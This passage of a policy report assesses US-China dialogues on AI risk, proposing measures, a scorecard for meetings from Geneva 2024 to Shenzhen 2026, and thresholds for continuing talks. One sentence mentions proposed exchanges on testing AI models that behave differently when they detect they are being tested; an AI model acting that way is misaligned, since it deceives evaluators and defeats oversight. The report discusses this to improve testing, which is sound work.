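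The clearest case of dialogue failing to influence policy was on the Chinese side. When the Obama administration proposed official talks on strategic stability, Chinese experts seem to have advised unanimously that China should accept, and the Communist Party rejected the advice. These experts were far closer to power than most participants in AI dialogues. The Beijing meetings included generals, ambassadors and members of China's nuclear missile force. If a united group of that rank could not persuade the Party to accept talks, a consensus among AI scholars is weak evidence that Beijing will act.

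What participants learn can also go out of date. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) gives an estimate of 600, with 1,000 expected by 2030. The Chinese experts may have described their leaders' policy honestly in 2008, but an American planner who still relied on their account a decade later would have been badly surprised by this growth.

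The two sides disagree about why the series ended. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing American sanctions on its military's equipment department and the department's head, Li Shangfu. The Pentagon agency stopped its funding in 2019 and formally ended the series in March 2020. American officials complained that fewer senior Chinese officers were attending and that they were learning less from each meeting. Above all, they were frustrated that China would not begin official talks. They had threatened to end the semi-official series if it became a permanent substitute for official talks, and they wanted to follow through. Chinese participants blamed worsening relations, visa delays and harassment at American airports. They also thought Washington's hopes for official talks had been unrealistic and had got in the way of a useful dialogue.

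The governments did not hold a formal round of talks on nuclear arms control until November 2023, more than three years after the series closed.

Roberts, who had attended most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them, judged that the series had succeeded and "exceeded expectations". But nobody had written down those expectations, and the organisers began without clearly defined objectives beyond what they called mutual demystification, so the judgement is hard to check. Other reviews also came from organisations that had convened some of the talks. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) wrote *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* for the Pacific Forum, the main American organiser. The Pacific Forum also co-ran the series that Santoro (2022) revisited in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. Wheeler (2014) wrote *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* for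 the Institute for Defense Analyses, another convenor.

People who took part in a dialogue can still judge it accurately, and Roberts lists serious disappointments. The participants never agreed on what most threatened stability or on steps to reduce those risks. Some Americans thought China had gained more from the talks because its experts learned to criticise American policy more effectively. An outside evaluator could have asked the officials who ignored the participants' advice whether they had read it.

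### Common ground in documents

Researchers can also compare existing documents from the two countries. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 44 documents they collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database.

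They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most of the material showed the two countries understanding it the same way, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two authors graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had initially agreed, so readers can't tell how much the grades depended on who did the grading.

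| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

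The two countries have more in common on risks than on how to govern them, with at least moderate overlap on seven of the eight risks but only seven of the 12 governance approaches. The weak grade for information disclosure is discouraging for the AI incident channel, which would require companies to tell their governments about failures.

The sample complicates the comparison. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, with Biden's executive order on AI a major source, and only 22 came from companies. On the Chinese side, 115 of 241 came from companies. Some of the overlap is therefore between American officials and Chinese businesses. Siddiqui and colleagues reasonably argue that company papers show how firms apply regulations in practice, but a white paper from Alibaba does not commit Beijing to anything. Trump has also revoked the executive order, so part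 of the overlap they found in 2024 no longer reflects American policy.

Documents from the two countries can use similar words for different ideas. Both countries' documents mention dangerous chemicals, for example. Biden's order addressed whether AI made it easier to develop a chemical or biological weapon than existing sources such as the internet did. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models produced forbidden content, and grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. A model that avoided every forbidden phrase might pass the Chinese test and still help a skilled chemist. The paper notes this difference and grades the topic moderate, but a negotiator who read only the table could miss the difference.

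Even strong overlap does not mean the two governments have agreed to anything, because the researchers deliberately chose documents that address domestic audiences, in which neither government promises the other anything. Washington and Beijing could both require companies to be open with users while refusing to tell each other about a runaway AI agent. The topics with the most overlap may also be the least useful to negotiate, because each country is already doing what the other would ask for. The researchers were looking for promising subjects for dialogue, and they discussed in detail only those with strong or moderate overlap.

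*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects quotations about the most severe dangers, including some from joint statements. One of these is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed. Others come from IDAIS, including a call for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Signatures on an IDAIS statement show what some eminent Chinese scientists believe, but the Chinese government does not endorse the statement by letting them sign it.

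At a Brookings event in October 2026, experts suggested topics that depend less on shared principles. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Each country could use better tests at home even if the other did not. Kyle Chan's institution co-runs the longest of these AI dialogues, but he still thought official talks mattered a great deal, because people in China need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

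## Candidate measures, and how the AI talks score on them

Trump and Xi have given the official AI dialogue the backing that Chan thought it needed. Their governments will have to decide from time to time whether to put more or less effort into it. Ideally they would check whether AI incidents had become less likely to turn into crises, but such incidents are too rare for that.

### Why nobody can test the effect on risk directly

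Suppose that without a channel, 10% of serious AI incidents between the two countries would escalate, meaning that the victim's government would retaliate or put forces on alert. Suppose also that a channel cuts this to 5%. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. A standard test would compare incidents with the channel and incidents without it. The number of incidents it needs in each group is roughly

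*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the escalation rates, 0.10 and 0.05. Setting *z*₁ at 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the channel has no effect. Setting *z*₂ at 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call the test's power. The first term is then 2.80², or 7.84. The square bracket is 0.0900 + 0.0475, or 0.1375, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 incidents with the channel and another 430 without it.

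At three cross-border incidents a month, each group would take 12 years to fill. By then AI systems would have changed so much that the later incidents would be hard to compare with the earlier ones. At two incidents a year, each group would take more than two centuries. The governments would also have to experience about 65 escalations before they had an answer.

Even if a much better channel cut the escalation rate from 10% to 1%, the test would still need about 97 incidents in each group. The governments also won't switch the channel off at random to create a fair comparison, so changes in relations and technology would distort the result.

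The shortage of data also affects what the governments can negotiate. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because the necessary data did not exist, according to China Daily. 玉渊谭天 similarly argues that without incident reports, the governments have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. Such a record would be worth keeping even if it never grew large enough for a statistical test.

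### Ten measures that remain

Evaluators can still count things that a working channel would need. The ten measures in the table are original to this report, though several draw on published proposals, including 玉渊谭天's call for reporting deadlines, Wu's questions in The Straits Times about who would be at each end of the line, and Triolo's suggestion to VOA of dedicated technical staff. Sheehan and Chan hoped the November round would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents.

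| Measure | What to count | Source | Who can check | Level of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds on time | AI rounds held by the date both governments published | Readouts | Anyone | Meeting |
| Right people present | Technical and military officials in each delegation | Delegation lists | Anyone, if the lists are public | Meeting |
| Matching commitments | Promises that appear in both governments' texts | Published texts | Anyone | Output |
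| Definition of an incident | A written definition with examples | Joint text | Anyone, if it is public | Output |
| Named contacts | Duty offices and deputies at each end | Contact list | Both governments | Output |
| Drill results | Share of test messages answered, and how quickly | Logs at both ends | Both governments | Behaviour, in practice runs only |
| Dated tasks | Tasks other than meetings finished by their deadline | Published work plan | Anyone, for laws and budgets | Output or behaviour change |
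| Observable behaviour | Mainly the share of known incidents in which a warning came first | Channel logs; victims' reports | Both governments; sometimes journalists | Behaviour change |
| Survival of a shock | Whether the next expected contact took place within three months of its due date | Calendars and readouts | Anyone | Meeting |
| Costs | Sensitive details disclosed; domestic measures postponed | Internal reviews | Each government, for its own side | None; costs count against the other results |

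The measure of warnings is a share of the incidents that meet the agreed threshold, because messages about trivial events would inflate a simple total. If ten incidents meet the threshold in a year, and the responsible government warns the victim's government about six of them before it finds out by itself, the score is 60%.

### Scoring well without reducing risk

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, warned in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will distort it. Most of these measures would be easy to distort.

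A government can meet the deadline for a round by holding a short meeting without substance. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that after the farm trade group's November meeting, the two governments announced no specific agreements and no calendar for later meetings. An AI round with the same outcome would still meet the deadline. VOA reported that the AI round might take place "around or during" the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, so either government could also later describe the presidents' conversation there as the promised round. A separate session with a published agenda would be harder to fake.

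Attendance is almost as easy a measure to satisfy. A ministry can send an engineer who has no authority to speak, or a colonel who reads out a prepared statement. It helps if the same people return and can answer questions from the previous round. Each delegation also needs someone who can get records from AI companies. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that governments would use an alert system effectively.

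Negotiators can produce matching commitments by choosing something both governments already do, as largely happened with the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. They can also agree to define an incident so narrowly that no real case fits. Evaluators should therefore test any definition on past cases. A definition that excluded both the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach would be of little use.

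A contact list could name a junior official who has to ask permission before replying, or someone who left the job a year ago. Test calls would reveal this if nobody warned the duty officers beforehand. Drills have a similar weakness if the organisers choose only easy scenarios. Liao said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war are still lacking. Independent experts could write some, so that neither government chooses the scenarios it is tested on.

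Governments can meet deadlines by setting easy tasks or by listing work someone else is already doing. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China may be slow but California could go first. If the state then passed a stricter reporting law, the federal government should not list it as an achievement of its dialogue. A useful task would have a named office responsible for it, a deadline and something outsiders can observe.

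Such tasks would fit naturally in the action plan that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to draw up when they met in Shenzhen. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the plan is for constructive and stable strategic relations. The newspaper's account of the meeting mentions neither a deadline nor any AI task for the plan.

Warnings are harder to game, but a government could still warn about every embarrassing accident and stay silent about the one incident that exposes a military program. It could also raise its share by keeping incidents from becoming known, so the count needs reports from victims. Even a perfect score would not measure prevention. Abiri pointed out in Caixin that incident reports only help after something has gone wrong, so at least one of the dated tasks should concern what developers do before releasing a system.

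Other changes in behaviour are harder to interpret. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that by early December, Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. The controls would suit Bessent's aim of keeping dangerous models away from criminals, but they would also give Beijing more control over a valuable technology during a dispute about chips. If China adopts them, evaluators should record a change in behaviour without assuming that the dialogue caused it.

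A dialogue can survive many shocks if it covers nothing that either government considers important. Officials can also exaggerate how severe a shock was. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American AI models, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation "groundless". The two governments still discussed AI in New York 12 days later, which is mildly encouraging. But The Straits Times mentions no Chinese threat to retaliate, so the dispute does not meet the earlier definition of a shock.

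The talks' drawbacks are the easiest to hide. An agency that postpones a safety rule to protect the talks can describe the rule as under review. Legislators could detect this by recording the planned date of each domestic AI rule before a round of talks and asking about any delay afterwards. Not every delay would be due to the talks. *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance could delay a rule even if there were no talks.

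Governments can reduce the other main downside, the loss of sensitive information, by sharing less. China Daily reports that Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which each government would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would expose little, but a message that repeats a newspaper report isn't much use in a crisis. Evaluators should score the downsides of sharing separately from the usefulness of the warnings, because a government can easily reduce the downsides by sending less useful warnings.

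### The scorecard

The scores in the next table are also this report's own. "Met", "partly" and "not met" describe what the public record supports. "Not known" means the public record has no information or is inconclusive, and some of these measures may have been met in private. "Does not apply" marks measures that make sense only once the governments have agreed to create an incident channel.

| Measure | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
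|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next AI round on time | Not met: no date announced, no second round known | Not known | Not known: November round unconfirmed | Not known |
| Right people present | Partly: technical ministries, but no Chinese military listed | Not known | Not known: economic officials led the preparatory talks | Not known |
| Matching commitments | Not met | Met: human control over nuclear use | Met: a dialogue and an incident channel | Not met: only American officials describe a military understanding |
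| Definition of an incident | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not met | Not met |
| Named contacts | Not known | Not known | Partly: lead negotiators, but no duty offices | Not known |
| Drill results | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not known | Not known |
| Dated tasks other than meetings | Not met: none announced | Not met: none announced | Not met: no opening date for the channel | Not met: no timetable for "joint guardrails" |
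| Observable behaviour | Not known | Not known: command systems are secret | Not known: no warning reported | Not known: no new military orders reported |
| Survival of a shock | Not known: it lapsed without a clear shock | Not known | Not known: depends on the November round | Met, for the summit: it followed new chip rules by three days |
| Costs | Not known | Not known | Not known | Partly: chip rules went ahead; information shared not known |

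The three clear successes are the matching texts the governments produced in Lima and Washington, and the Shenzhen summit, which they held despite the chip dispute. None of these is a change in behaviour. Geneva is the only meeting where the record shows technical ministries taking part, but the governments made no commitments there. They did make commitments in Washington, without showing who would carry them out. A delegation like China's in Geneva, with military officers added, could now work on the Washington text.

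Two statements should count as matching commitments only if they commit the same people to the same action. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Bessent's account beside Xinhua's, and both mention human involvement or control. Shenzhen still scores low on this measure because Xi's published remark was not specifically about the military.

A scorer using news summaries could easily miss the difference. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the understanding introduces "shared safeguards", then notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

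Shenzhen can also be scored against what Bessent wanted from it. According to Business Standard, he expected the two countries to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of AI, and the oral understanding on military decisions is some progress on that. He also expected an exchange on model testing, but no published account shows one. KJZZ similarly said the trip as a whole had led mostly to agreements to keep talking.

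### Why the scores should stay separate

The Washington column shows that a single score would be arbitrary, because it would depend on how the unknowns are counted. If "met" earns one point and "partly" earns half a point, Washington has 1.5 points out of ten, or 15%, when all six unknowns count as failures. Leaving out the unknowns gives 1.5 out of four, or 38%. Counting them all as "met" gives 7.5 out of ten, or 75%.

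Adding also lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another, although a warning succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of noticing an incident in time and a 90% chance of then reporting it. The government has an 80% chance of deciding to warn its rival and a 90% chance of reaching the right office, and the rival has a 50% chance of believing the warning. These invented figures average 72%, but if the steps are independent, the chance that a warning succeeds is their product, or about 16%. Raising the chance of reaching the right office to 100% would increase that only to 18%, while raising the chance of timely detection to 100% would double it.

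Weights could in principle reflect how much each measure matters, but the two governments want different things from the dialogue, so each would choose weights that favoured its own aims. China could give more weight to meetings between equals, and the United States to warnings and tests. They could argue about the weights for years without learning anything new about the channel. Publishing the whole table is more useful because readers can see which entry is limiting the others.

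### Measuring confidential talks

Diplomats can reasonably object that measurement would spoil the talks. If officials expect every admission to appear in a public report, they will admit less. A government may also refuse to send a warning that domestic opponents could use against it, and China could leave a dialogue that seemed designed to embarrass it.

Several of the measures don't require disclosing secrets. The governments can publish the date of a round, the ministries that attended and the text they agreed on without revealing what anyone said. The secrecy objection is stronger for contact lists, drill results, warnings and costs.

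Officials could report these to legislators in closed session. A 1972 act, which Congress extended in 2022, already requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements and of some important non-binding ones, and allows it to send secret texts in classified form. A yearly report on the AI channel could add the number of warnings in each direction, the slowest replies, and any incident that the government first heard about from someone else. It should go to leading members of both parties, so that neither party can describe its contents unchallenged. The date of each report should be public, because otherwise the government could quietly stop writing them.

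The United States and the Soviet Union combined secrecy with some accountability in the 1970s. Under their 1972 arms-control agreements, a joint commission discussed suspected violations in private and could publish its proceedings only if both sides consented. In 1978 the US State Department nevertheless gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and published, an account of the questions each side had raised. The commission kept meeting, so the Soviet Union evidently tolerated a summary released years later, although it might have reacted differently to regular public reports during the discussions.

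China has no independent legislature that could play the same role. Its negotiators could report to the Communist Party's leaders, but outsiders would not see the report or know whether anyone had questioned it. American officials could still check China's response times, using the American log of when each Chinese reply arrived, but they would have to take China's word on detection and domestic reporting.

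The two governments could also publish a few joint figures after a delay of perhaps six months. One could be the share of test messages that each side acknowledged within an hour, which would reveal very little about either side's AI. The number of real warnings is more sensitive, because if there were only one in a year, journalists might work out which company was involved. The governments should therefore combine several years until the total is larger.

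Closed reporting could make a failing dialogue look better than it is, because only officials and a few legislators know about the failures. Legislators who oppose the talks could also leak a damaging detail without its context. Some secrecy still seems preferable to a public count of warnings, since governments worried about the count could reduce it by sending no warnings.

### Results that would justify expanding, changing or ending the talks

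Governments should decide what would count as failure before they know the results. Otherwise officials who support the dialogue can call any meeting a good start, and opponents can cite any disagreement as proof that it was pointless. George Chen, a partner at an American consultancy, considered the September talks a success because the two sides had committed to continue them, according to The Straits Times. That is a fair view of one meeting, but a dialogue could keep meeting that standard indefinitely without achieving anything else.

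Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reported. Chan told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The thresholds proposed below therefore require only a working line and some evidence that people use it.

| Decision | Results that would justify it |
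|---|---|
| Expand to another subject, such as model testing | By September 2027: two separate AI rounds, a written definition of an incident, and at least 10 of 12 unannounced test messages acknowledged within an hour by each side |
| Change the participants or the format | By the end of February 2027: no AI round since September 2026. Or by September 2027: rounds held, but no definition or no duty office |
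| End the dialogue but keep the channel | By September 2028: no completed task other than meetings, or a domestic safety rule postponed for more than six months because of the talks |
| Stop relying on the channel | Strong evidence that a government knowingly used it to present a deliberate attack as an accident |

The February date allows three months after the round due in November 2026. A conversation about risks would be enough for that round, since Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that this was the most realistic aim. If the following round also produced only a conversation, the governments should change who attends, perhaps by moving the incident channel from the trade talks to technical and military staff.

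Requiring 10 of 12 test messages to succeed allows for an occasional mistake but would rarely pass a bad line. A line that works 90% of the time would have about an 89% chance of passing, and one that works half the time would have about a 2% chance. A message missed on a public holiday should still count as a failure.

The dialogue and the channel need separate criteria because their drawbacks differ. Regular rounds take up senior officials' time and can give a government an excuse to postpone its own rules. A duty office costs little and might matter on only one day in a decade, so a few disappointing years are a poor reason to close it. Deliberate deception would be a better reason, because it would discredit later warnings. Governments should still require strong evidence of deception, since a company's mistaken account could make an honest warning look like a lie.

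Each government should also say beforehand whether export controls could end the talks. On 4 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News. If Beijing intends to judge the dialogue partly by whether Washington relaxes its chip rules, American officials need to know that before they commit to it. The two governments could then agree that a chip dispute may delay a round of talks but not a reply to a warning.

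There may be no serious incident before September 2027. In that case, the share of warnings sent could not be calculated, and the governments would have to rely on the drills.
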